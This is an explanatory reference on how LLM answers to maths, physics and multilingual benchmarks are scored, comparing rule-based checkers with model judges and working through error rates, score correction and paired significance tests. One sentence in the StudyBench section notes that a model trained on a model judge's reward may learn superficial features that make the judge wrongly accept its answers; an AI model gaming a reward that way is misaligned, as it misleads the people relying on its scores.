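The team wanted to know why models that can solve each step of a maths problem often fail the whole problem. It gave models different amounts of help and counted how often they succeeded. The checker that did the counting has four stages:

1. It extracts the answer from the box.
2. It parses the answer as the type of object the question asks for, such as a number, a formula, a set or an interval. There are nine types.
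3. It tests by computer algebra whether the answer equals the reference.
4. It runs Math-Verify as another symbolic check.

If any stage fails, the checker does not accept the answer. The judge was Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model that read the response and the reference answer and gave a verdict.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 217 | 0 |
| Checker rejects | 59 | 124 |

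The same responses therefore score 54% with the checker and 69% with the judge. The two disagreed most often on formulas, marking 22% of them differently, compared with 11% of plain numbers.

Wang and colleagues report that the checker had no false positives in 400 responses. They put the highest plausible rate at 0.75%, using a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no false positives in 400 responses would be $(1-p)^{400}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3/400.

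This bound is a little optimistic. A false-positive rate is a share of the wrong answers, and if the checker's 217 acceptances are right, at most 183 of the 400 answers are wrong. With 183 as the denominator, the bound is 1.6%. The evidence is also indirect, because it is only that the judge accepted every answer the checker accepted. A wrong answer that fooled both scorers would go unnoticed, and a judge that accepts too much is more likely to miss such errors.

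### Who was right about the disputed answers

The team repeated the comparison on 997 responses with a much stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, instead of examining the 59 disputes. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 answers that the checker rejected and rejected one that the checker accepted. Of the 127, 125 were for NuminaMath problems, where answers take many forms, and two were among the 299 AIME responses, where answers are integers.

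One of the researchers then examined 40 of the 127 disputes without seeing either verdict. This blinding is weaker than it sounds, because the judge had accepted and the checker had rejected every response in the sample. Six responses ended before giving an answer, which left 34 to judge.

| Why the checker rejected the response | Disputes | Cases decided | Checker or reference at fault | Judge at fault |
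|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could not parse the answer | 75 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| It found no box | 35 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| It found the answer unequal to the reference | 17 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In all eight of the judge's errors in the second row, the response stopped in the middle of its reasoning, and GPT-5.5 gave it credit for that reasoning. Suppose the trace about the two coin tosses hits the token cap just after stating that two of the four outcomes have one head. The checker rejects the response because it finds no box. The judge accepts it because the reasoning is clearly heading toward the reference answer of 1/2, even though the model never gave that answer.

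Wang and colleagues scale each row up to its share of the 127 disputes, then blame the checker or a faulty reference answer for about 87 (68%) and the judge for about 40 (32%). If the six undecided responses also count against the judge, the split is closer to 60% and 40%.

The two scorers err in opposite directions because they handle unclear cases differently. The checker accepts an answer only after it has found it, parsed it and established that it equals the reference. It rejects anything it can't handle, so most of its errors are false negatives. The judge reads the whole response next to the reference answer without having to complete these steps, so it can accept a wrong answer because the response resembles a correct solution.

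Wang and colleagues put the checker's errors at 8.7% of all graded responses. That figure is low because most of the 997 responses were wrong, and the checker correctly rejected those. The checker accepted 168 answers and wrongly rejected about 87, so about 255 were correct and its false-negative rate was about 34%. The judge wrongly accepted 40 of the remaining 742, or about 5%. These are estimates, since nobody examined the 702 responses that both scorers rejected.

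By the same arithmetic, the models' true accuracy was about 25.6%. GPT-5.5's figure of 29.5% was closer to this than the checker's 16.9%. The team still kept the checker because its experiment compared models with and without help. Help can lead a model to write a long partial solution, and a judge that gives credit for partial solutions would make the help look more useful than it was. This is a good reason to prefer the checker in that experiment, but it wouldn't apply to a benchmark where every model finishes its answers.

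The checker's strictness still affected the team's main result. Each of six models could solve every step separately but never the whole problem on 33% to 48% of the problems. After the team removed problems that a language model had flagged as grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%. Only models within one point of each other changed places in the ranking. The correction is rough, because the language model agreed with human reviewers about grading errors on only 69% of the problems that people had also reviewed.

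The team found ten defective reference answers among its 354 problems, including one that gave 4884 instead of 49,894 and one that listed only one of two solutions. Another problem had two parts, and Qwen3-8B boxed the right answer to each part in all eight attempts, but the checker read only the last box and marked all eight wrong.

### A judge for whatever the rules reject

*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of scorer in sequence on physics problems from textbooks and olympiads. A rule-based checker marks each answer first, with separate rules for nine types of answer, including short phrases such as "tidal forces". DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, then judges every answer the rules reject. It receives the problem, the official solution, the reference answer and the tested model's full solution. It is instructed to ignore the quality of the derivation and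 to accept equivalent units, reasonable rounding and errors of about 2% on estimation problems.

Qwen3-8B answered 280 olympiad sub-problems 24 times each, for 6,720 answers. The rules accepted 739. The judge accepted 1,753 of the remaining 5,981, for a total of 2,492. Qwen3-8B would score 11.0% with the rules alone and 37.1% with both stages.

The rules accepted only 739 of the 2,492 answers counted as correct, so their recall (the share of correct answers that a scorer accepts) was 29.65% and their false-negative rate was about 70%. These figures assume that every answer accepted by either the rules or the judge was correct. The team never sent the answers that the rules accepted to the judge. GPT-5.5 was at fault in 32% of disputes. If the same share of the judge's 1,753 acceptances were mistakes, the rules' recall would still be only about 38%.

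The strict checker and the model judge almost never disagreed on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The answers that the checker rejected but the judge accepted were mostly equations, intervals, numbers, ordered lists and phrases. For example, the judge accepted $k$ for $k_B$ (two ways of writing Boltzmann's constant) and an interval written as an inequality.

When StudyBench's scorer provides the reward for training a model, the team uses only the rules. Superficial features of a response can lead a model judge to wrongly accept it, and a model in training may learn to produce them.

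### Error rates by type of scorer

Rule-based checkers do much better in maths than on StudyBench's physics problems. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, reports that their recall is 86% to 93% in maths but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Like this reference, it defines one error rate as a share of the wrong answers and the other as a share of the correct answers.

The review takes its rates from other teams' work. The first two rows of the table come from Cai and colleagues, who measured a rule-based checker and a model judge on MATH-500. The third row covers AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores maths solutions, tested on a set whose wrong answers researchers had made artificially. The remaining rows are the estimates worked out above.

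| Scorer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Strict checker, 997 maths responses | close to 0% | about 34% |
| GPT-5.5, the same responses | about 5% | under 1% |
| StudyBench's rules, physics | 0% (assumed) | about 70% |

AceMath-7B-RM shows that not all models mark generously. Rules can also be generous when they test something easier than correctness. In programming benchmarks, the scorer runs the model's code on a set of tests, and code with a bug passes if no test triggers the bug. The review reports that when researchers gave the benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, scores fell by up to 28.9%. It concludes that whether a scorer is too generous or too strict depends on what it checks and who built it.

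The review also reports that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by rules were correct. This is a share of the rejections, so it depends on how good the models were and isn't comparable to an error rate measured over correct answers. If a checker rejects 10.4% of correct answers and all wrong ones, 29% of its rejections will be correct answers for a model that is right 80% of the time, but under 3% will be for a model that is right 20% of the time.

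Xin defined checker errors differently, without using model outputs. The audit applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Some rewrites are equivalent to the correct answer, so a checker that rejects one has made an error, and no person has to confirm it. Math-Verify often made this error. Other rewrites change the meaning, such as by adding one to a number, so accepting one is an error. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is claimed to support.

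| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Inputs with a verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math's text rules | 95.2% | 100% | spaces and punctuation |
| Text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% | unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 79.9% | 100% | spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% | spaces and punctuation |

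The checker in the second row accepted every rewrite it finished checking, and lost marks only when it crashed or timed out. A developer could improve it by repairing the parser, while the other checkers need better normalisation.

The failures also differ by type of answer. Math-Verify in its LaTeX setting rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets but 0.2% of the square roots, while DeepSeek-Math's text rules rejected 35.1% of the square roots. DeepSeek-Math's rules did better overall, but they would look worse than Math-Verify on a benchmark with many square roots.

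Xin made up 2,000 of the reference answers because sets and intervals were rare in the real ones. Without the made-up answers, the acceptance rates were 87.8%, 88.3%, 84.1% and 57.5%, in the order of the table. Xin says removing them preserves the ranking, but the first two checkers swap places.

Three of the checkers rejected every answer that was off by one. The fourth allows an error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejected all of these answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was above. Its overall false-positive rate of 16% reflects the share of large numbers in the audit. On AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, it would never accept an answer that was off by one.

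### Training a model to mark

A general-purpose model used as a judge has to infer from its prompt how strict to be, whereas a trained answer-checker learns this from examples that people or other models have already marked. xVerify is a family of such trained checkers from Ding Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind StudyBench).

The team collected 191,600 responses by having 19 models answer questions from 24 datasets, and used about 37,000 of them for training. GPT-4o marked each training response twice, with a different prompt each time. People marked the responses on which its verdicts differed and those to the harder maths problems.

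To vary the training data, the team then replaced option letters with numerals, added irrelevant options, wrote three to five equivalent forms of each maths answer, and used more than 1,000 different wordings for the sentence that states the answer. It trained 14 models on this data, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. xVerify reads the question, the whole response and the reference answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect".

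People marked all the responses in the two test sets. The harder test used datasets that were not used in training. On its maths questions, Math-Verify judged 87.7% of responses correctly, GPT-4o 94.8%, the smallest xVerify 91.9% and the 14B version 95.7%. Accuracy overstates Math-Verify's performance, because a strict checker can easily reject wrong answers. Its F1 score, which gives no credit for correct rejections, was 64.2%, against 90.2% for the 14B xVerify.

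The team that builds a checker also chooses its tests, so independent results are more informative. The independent results here come from two unrelated test sets, both called VerifyBench.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, from Zhejiang University and the company Meituan) tests scorers on 1,000 questions whose answers are numbers, expressions, option letters or text. Each question has one correct and one wrong response, and at least two people marked every response. A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which five strong judges split three to two. Of these, 709 are wrong, so a scorer that rejected every response would be right 70.9% of the time.

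| Scorer | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify | 66.95% | 76.00% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.25% | 54.70% |
| GPT-4o | 93.15% | 72.60% |
| xVerify-8B | 91.95% | 83.10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.85% | 87.90% |

Math-Verify scores 26 points below GPT-4o on the first set but above it on the second. The second set contains mostly wrong answers that some judges had accepted, which favors a strict checker. On the first set, Math-Verify was right on 85.6% of numeric answers but only 51.6% of text answers, which is hardly better than rejecting them all.

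The judges rejected correct answers too. Yan and colleagues found that they often rejected a list of values because its order differed from the reference, or an expression because it was not simplified. The judges depend heavily on the reference answer. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, because it had to work out for itself whether the response was right.

The other *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 3,989 university-level and competition questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. All the responses come from one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and average more than 4,500 tokens. People marked 45% of the responses correct.

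Li and colleagues conclude that trained checkers are more accurate, while general models recognise more of the correct answers. Most of the general models fit this pattern, but the best one, Qwen3-14B, was about as accurate as the best trained checker. With the full response as input and plenty of room to reason, it was right on 91.1% of the responses, compared with 90.9% for the best xVerify model. In maths, Qwen3-14B recognised 80% of the correct answers, while the four xVerify models recognised between 54% and 65%. General models are harder to predict, though. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, one smaller and one larger than Qwen3-14B, were both right on only about 84% to 85% of responses overall.

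A judge's settings matter as much as the choice of model. When the team limited verdicts to 8 tokens, the Qwen3 models returned no usable verdicts because they write out their reasoning first. A scorer that counts a missing verdict as "wrong" would make them look like extremely strict judges. Since xVerify marks roughly nine in ten responses correctly on both VerifyBench sets, its rejection of almost everything in the NAVER test probably also came from a fault in the setup.

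### The grader's language

A judge's verdict should depend on an answer's content, whatever its language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this on five tasks that together covered 25 languages. In each language, they gave five judges the same questions and the datasets' reference answers, so an ideal judge would accept every answer.

On MGSM, the translated maths test, Aya Expanse accepted 56% of the answers, Llama-3.3 64% and GPT-4o 85%. To measure consistency, Fu and Liu used Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often the verdicts in different languages agree ($P$) with how often they would agree by chance ($P_e$):

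$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average was about 0.3, which Fu and Liu take as evidence that the judges are unreliable.

Kappa can be low even when disagreements are rare. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers on the question-answering test XQuAD, but its kappa there was only 0.14. If a judge accepts a share $s$ of the answers, chance agreement is $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, which is 95.4% for GPT-3.5. A kappa of 0.14 therefore means that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time. The same calculation for MGSM gives about 80% for GPT-4o and 59% for Llama-3.3, so their verdicts on maths answers did often differ between languages.

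The judges had no separate reference answer, so on MGSM they had to work out whether the answer was right, which is harder than matching. Fu and Liu also ran their tests before Google's researchers corrected MGSM, so a judge that rejected $40 for the mistranslated German question about glasses would have been right. Because every answer was meant to be correct, the study couldn't show whether judges accept wrong answers more often in some languages than in others.

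A majority vote of three open judges reached a kappa of 0.22 on MGSM, compared with 0.10 for the worst of the three and 0.26 for Qwen2.5 alone. Voting protects a team that doesn't know which judge is bad, but a good judge alone can do better.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, the October 2026 study that also checked the language of 972 responses, compared a judge with exact match. Ten open models answered questions from three tests in six languages. The team varied the language of the question and the language it requested for the response, which gave 36 responses per question from each model. It then asked each model, in each of the six languages, whether its own answer was true, and recorded the probability the model gave to "True". (The "verifier" in the title is this last prompt, not the scorer.)

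The prompt's language can't affect accuracy, because the model has already written its answer by then. It did change how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy, by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the other two languages, the question's language mattered more for accuracy on MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, but this depended on the test.

M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for multilingual use, marked the responses. Five reviewers marked a sample without seeing its verdicts.

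| Test | Judge agreed with reviewers | Share marked correct, judge minus reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| LSQA (history, geography and culture) | 81.6% | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA | 89.8% | −7.7 points |
| MMMLU | 69.3% | +28.1 points |

The same judge was too strict on open questions and far too lenient on multiple choice. On MMMLU, it marked 66.0% of responses correct, while the reviewers marked 37.9% correct. It accepted 55 responses where the model had picked the wrong option. Exact match on the option letter agreed with the reviewers about the chosen option 98.1% of the time, so the team used it for MMMLU and kept the judge for the other two tests.

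The scoring method changed the comparison between languages. The models scored 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones with exact match, but only 3.8 points higher with the judge. Responses that the team requested in English ranked first with exact match and last with the judge.

The reviewers marked a response wrong if it chose the right option but justified it incorrectly, so exact match, which checks only the option letter, agreed with their overall marks only 85.6% of the time. The judge accepted 47% of the responses the reviewers marked wrong, and about 37% of those with the wrong letter. Neither scorer could detect bad translations, and the reviewers found serious defects in 38 of 144 translated MMMLU items.

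On LSQA, the judge marked the same share of responses correct as the reviewers did when the team had requested English or Korean, but its share was 14 points lower than theirs for Hindi. With only about 50 responses per language, the size of that gap is uncertain. Still, a benchmark that relied on this judge could make models look weaker in Hindi than they are.

### Choosing between rules and judges

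The argument for using model judges is that they can accept correct answers that are paraphrased. When answers can be worded in many ways, a strict checker can miss a third or more of the correct ones. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the judge's average score was also closer to the true score.

Anyone can inspect and rerun a rule-based checker, while a model judge may become unavailable. The platform that Wang and colleagues used withdrew Qwen3-8B-Base before they had finished their tests, although the model's weights are public. Strict checkers also rarely accept wrong answers, so a correct mark is strong evidence that the model solved the problem, though a rejection is much weaker evidence that it failed.

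A model judge adds little when answers are option letters or whole numbers. GPT-5.5 and the strict checker disagreed on only 0.7% of the AIME responses, and on MMMLU the judge made the marking much worse. Rules do worst on formulas and short phrases, so a judge is worth using there despite its errors, provided it has the reference answer and people have checked a sample of its verdicts in every language of the test.

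A combined scorer could also send the judge only the answers that the checker found but couldn't parse. In the GPT-5.5 comparison, the judge was nearly always right about these and nearly always wrong when there was no box. Sending it only the 75 unparsed answers would have recovered about 72 of the 87 correct answers the checker had rejected, and accepted three or four wrong ones. Those figures are based on 22 examined cases, and the team did not test such a scorer.

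## Safeguards for trustworthy comparisons

Many disagreements between rule-based checkers and model judges arise because the same answer can have several written forms. Test developers can avoid these disagreements by asking only for answers with one written form, such as whole numbers or option letters.

### Answers with one written form

When the reference answer is a whole number like 73, comparing text works about as well as computer algebra or a model judge. Questions with whole-number answers avoid most comparison faults, such as rejecting 0.5 for 1/2, and are easy to mark, but they don't prevent extraction errors. Every AIME answer is a whole number, yet Qwen3-8B scored 5% on AIME 2024 with a scorer that often looked for the answer in the wrong place.

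Whole numbers can still cause scoring problems, because countries write numbers like 2,000 in different ways. AIME avoids this by keeping every answer below 1,000. Evaluators can also use the prompt to request plain digits without separators, but a model that ignores the request will lose marks for its format.

The larger drawback of a test that accepts only whole-number answers is that it can't assess proofs or explanations. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that tests models on maths competitions soon after they take place, using both final-answer and proof questions. A program marks the final answers, and two experts independently grade each proof against a marking scheme. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four final-answer competitions but scored 38% on the proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad problems are also harder,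 so the gap doesn't measure proof-writing alone.

Developers sometimes rewrite a problem so that its answer is a whole number, as the DAPO team did by asking for a + b + c instead of (a + √b)/c. This changes the problem slightly, because the new question reveals the form of the answer and adds a final step. Asking for an option letter has a different drawback, because a model can rule out wrong options without being able to write the right answer in the user's language.

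### Marking that others can repeat

Evaluators should score every model in a table with the same scorer and settings. This prevents the most basic mistakes, but the scorer can still reject more correct answers from one model than from another. Evaluators should therefore store the complete outputs, including the thinking traces, so that anyone who finds a fault in the scoring can rescore every model without rerunning it.

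Rerunning a model may not be possible. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured eight open models through a commercial service in May and June 2026. By mid-July the provider had withdrawn four of them. Sarkar could still redo much of the analysis because the study had saved 293 raw outputs.

*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports that its maths scorer may have rejected correct answers from a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, but Qwen's complete responses were no longer available. The audit re-examined only 24 of the 77 Qwen outputs that the scorer had not marked correct, compared with about 93% of DeepSeek's in one of its two settings. Restoring marks on the basis of this audit would favour DeepSeek, because most of the Qwen outputs were not re-examined.

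Scorers should also count outputs without a readable answer separately from wrong answers. Suppose a scorer marks 350 of 500 answers correct and 110 wrong, and finds no readable answer in the other 40. The score is 70%, but it would be 78% if all 40 outputs contained correct answers. Keeping a separate count takes almost no extra work, though it doesn't include answers that the scorer extracted wrongly.

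Some of the 40 outputs may have hit the token cap. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with seven caps and changed nothing else. These are four of the results.

| Token cap | Accuracy | Outputs that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Verma recommends testing caps on a separate set of questions, raising the cap until almost no outputs reach it and the score stops rising. The right cap depends on the model and the task, so each pairing requires some extra computing.

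Test software can also cause missing answers. An earlier version of Sarkar's study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. However, Sarkar's program dropped any request that took longer than 60 seconds, and reasoning models can easily take longer. Sarkar withdrew the claim, but nobody could confirm the cause because the provider had retired the models by then. In a later test of 11 models, eight returned invalid output with a budget of 1,500 tokens, and all 11 returned valid output with 8,000.

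When answers can take many forms, evaluators can report strict and lenient scores as a range. In the comparison of the strict checker with GPT-5.5, the range would be 16.9% to 29.5%, which includes the estimated true accuracy of 25.6%. This works only if the strict scorer almost never accepts a wrong answer and the lenient one almost never rejects a correct one.

Many judges don't meet that condition. The model judge that *Checking the Checkers* cites for MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. It would score a model with a true accuracy of 80% at 73.8%, so its score is not an upper limit. Reporting the range also requires a second round of marking. The ranges of two models often overlap, and then someone has to look at the answers.

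### Checking answers by hand

Human reviewers should start with answers that two scorers mark differently, because at least one scorer must be wrong. In MathArena, a rule-based parser converts the boxed answer to a SymPy expression and compares it with the reference, and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately judges whether the two answers are equivalent. When the results differ, a person reads the response and repairs the parser if necessary.

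The MathArena team also built a viewing tool that flags three other warning signs: very short outputs, parser errors, and correct answers that appear in the trace but that the parser didn't extract. If a model often produces very short outputs, the team may rerun it through a different provider, since the first one probably limits the number of tokens. These checks are practical on a test of 130 final-answer problems, where a single parser error matters a lot, but they would take far longer on a benchmark with thousands of questions.

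Checking only disagreements misses errors that both scorers make, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the answers on which the scorers agree. Often they will find no errors, and the rule of three, which Wang and colleagues used for their strict checker, then gives the highest error rate that this result still allows. For $n$ answers without an error, the 95% upper limit is the error rate $u$ at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

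$$(1-u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-u) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $u$, $\ln(1-u)$ is close to $-u$, so

$$u \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the reviewers find no errors in $n = 400$ answers, the limit is 0.75%. If they find one, it rises to about 4.7/$n$, or 1.2%.

Small samples give weak guarantees. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) studied judges that look for errors in answers based on supplied documents. The researchers tried to induce a particular false claim in each answer, but sometimes the judge flagged an answer that had avoided the claim. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found no clear false alarms among them. In 22 the judge had spotted a different error, in two the researchers' label was wrong, and one was unclear. The review showed that most of the apparent mistakes came from the labels' narrow definition of an error. But finding no false alarms in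 25 cases is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 12%.

The limit on the scorer's error rate applies only to the kind of answer that people checked. Finding no scoring errors in one model's English answers doesn't show that the scorer can read Bengali digits or handle another model's formatting. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 checked answers with no errors. Doing this for each of MGSM's 11 languages takes 3,300 answers, or 110 hours at two minutes each.

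Reviewers should see disputed and undisputed answers mixed together, without the verdicts. If a sample contains only disputed answers, as in Wang and colleagues' audit, reviewers can infer the verdicts.

Adding more model judges is a poor substitute for human judges. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading model judges provide about as much information as two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

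### Correcting a score for known errors

If evaluators know a scorer's false-positive rate $a$ and false-negative rate $b$, they can work back from the observed accuracy $p$ to the true accuracy $t$. The starting point is the formula for observed accuracy:

$$p = a + t(1-a-b).$$

Subtracting $a$ and dividing by $1-a-b$ gives

$$t = \frac{p-a}{1-a-b}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues derive it for model judges, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

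Take the MATH-500 judge again, with $a$ = 33.6% and $b$ = 16.2%, and suppose it gives a model 70%. Then

$$t = \frac{0.700-0.336}{1-0.336-0.162} = \frac{0.364}{0.502} \approx 72.5\%.$$

The correction moves the score by only 2.5 points, because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel at this level, but it makes the estimate less certain. On 500 questions, the 70% score has a standard error of 2.0 points. Dividing by 0.502 about doubles that to 4.1 points, even if the evaluators know $a$ and $b$ exactly. The 95% interval for the corrected score runs from about 64% to 81%.

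In practice, people have to estimate $a$ and $b$ by marking a sample of answers themselves, called a calibration set. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. If $m_0$ is the number of wrong answers in the calibration set, $m_1$ the number of correct ones and $n$ the number of test questions, the variance is

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + t^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_1}}{(1-a-b)^2}.$$

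With 100 wrong and 100 correct answers in the calibration set, the standard error in the example grows to 7.2 points. Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the labels between correct and wrong answers to shorten the interval. Here their rule calls for about 124 correct and 76 wrong answers, which lowers the standard error only to 7.0 points.

The evaluators would have done better to skip the judge and have people mark 200 randomly chosen answers from the test. The share marked correct would have had a standard error of about 3.2 points. Lee and colleagues found that correcting a judge's scores works better than using human marks alone only when the judge is accurate enough. By their formula, a judge with equal error rates on correct and wrong answers has to mark more than about 85% of each kind correctly, even with an unlimited number of test questions. None of the seven judges they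 tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, was accurate enough. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was.

The correction widens the interval less when the judge is more accurate. With the error rates estimated for GPT-5.5 in the earlier audit, about 5% and under 1%, dividing by $1-a-b$ would widen the interval by only about 6%.

Correction also assumes that the error rates apply to the model under test. A negative result is a clear sign that they don't. For example, if the MATH-500 judge gave a model 30%, its corrected accuracy would be −7%. Usually, though, when the rates don't apply, the corrected score is wrong but looks plausible.

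Fiedler tested this on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. The questions have lettered answers, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the true gap between the two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the table, a positive number means Gemma 3 12B leads.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw judge scores | Corrected, same error rates for both models | Corrected, separate error rates | PPI++ |
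|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval, from −49 to −19, excluded the true gap. Mistral Large could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Mistral Large's value of $1-a-b$ (Youden's J) was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction formula divides by this value, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates.

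Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

The last column uses PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts with the model's accuracy on a hand-marked sample of its answers, then adjusts this figure by part of the difference between the judge's scores on the whole test and on the sample. If the judge is bad, the method gives that difference little weight and relies mostly on the hand-marked answers. PPI++ was the only method that got the direction of the gap right in biology, although it made the gap about three times too large. It requires a new hand-marked sample for every model.

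Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before correcting anything. In biology, the difference was clearly not zero, a sign that the models should not share error rates. In maths, the difference could have been zero for both judges, yet correcting with shared rates gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points when the models were practically tied. A difference that could be zero is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates, especially when the gap between the models is small.

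### Comparing languages

A complete design varies the languages of the question, the reasoning and the answer. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) is a plan for such an experiment. It has no results yet, but it shows how many runs a careful design needs. A program generates 240 questions with known answers in English and seven other languages. For each of the seven languages, the question, the reasoning, both or neither can be in that language, and the answer always has a neutral form. The all-English version is the same for all seven languages, which leaves 22 versions of each question. With three models and three limits on the length of the reasoning, the experiment needs 240 × 22 × 3 × 3 = 47,520 runs.

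To test the effect of the answer language, Zhu and Wang plan to save the model's state just before it answers and continue from that point eight times, once for each answer language. The question and reasoning are identical in all eight continuations, so any difference in accuracy comes from the last step. They set the answer language by adding a short code in plain Latin characters to each continuation. A table in the shared part of the prompt defines the codes, so the instruction takes the same form for every language.

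The plan also covers models that ignore the requested reasoning language. Zhu and Wang compare all runs by the language requested, which medical researchers call an intention-to-treat analysis, and report compliance separately. Dropping the Swahili runs in which the model reasoned in English would distort the comparison. Some models switch language more often on harder problems, so the remaining Swahili runs would contain a larger share of easy ones. Comparing all runs measures the effect of asking for Swahili, which equals the effect of reasoning in Swahili only if nearly all runs comply.

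Each language also needs its own rules for reading numbers. An easy way to test them is to have a native speaker list the number formats its speakers use, write every reference answer in each format, and check that the scorer accepts them all. For MGSM, these formats would include 2.000 and 2 000 in French and ২০০০ in Bengali. This test would have exposed the errors in Kaggle's code before anyone ran a model.

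The right token limit depends on what the test is meant to measure, because an equal limit leaves less room for reasoning in languages such as Amharic. If the aim is to measure how well a model reasons, evaluators can apply Verma's procedure to each language and raise the limit until almost no outputs reach it. If the aim is to measure what a user gets for a fixed price, an equal limit is fair, and the gap it causes is part of the result. Zhu and Wang use three equal limits for the trace and reserve separate tokens for the answer, so a long trace can't use up the answer's tokens.

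### Testing paired answers

When two runs cover the same questions, evaluators can compare them question by question with McNemar's test, as MGSM-Pro does. For example, they could compare a model's answers to the 250 MGSM questions in French when it reasons in English with its answers when it reasons in French.

| | French reasoning right | French reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English reasoning right | 198 | 17 |
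| English reasoning wrong | 5 | 30 |

The scores are 86.0% with English reasoning and 81.2% with French. On 22 questions, only one of the two runs is correct, and on 17 of these it is the English run. If the language made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 in either direction would occur about 1.7% of the time, so the gap is probably real.

A test that ignores the pairing treats the two runs as if they had used different questions. It puts the chance of a gap this large at about 15%, so the evaluators would probably conclude that they had found no real difference.

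The scores alone don't show how easily a gap this large could arise by chance. If the runs had disagreed on 72 questions, 42 one way and 30 the other, the scores would still be 86.0% and 81.2%, but a gap this large would come up by chance about one time in five. The test needs no extra runs, but it requires the result for each question, which published tables rarely include.

When a benchmark contains several versions of each problem, as MGSM-Pro does, or several attempts at each question, a permutation test is safer than McNemar's test. It randomly swaps the two runs' results, keeping all versions of a problem together, and counts how often the gap after swapping is at least as large as the real one.

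All these tests assume that the answers were scored correctly. If the scorer rejects more correct answers in French than in English, its errors will appear as a significant difference between the languages in a paired test.

### Testing whether the ranking holds

To check whether a ranking depends on the scorer, evaluators can score the stored outputs with every method they could reasonably defend and rank the models under each. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen3-32B ranked first of the three Qwen3 models under five of the seven methods that the NAVER team applied. That count is more useful to a reader than the result from any single method. Evaluators should choose the scorers before they see the rankings, or they may be tempted to drop those that give inconvenient results.

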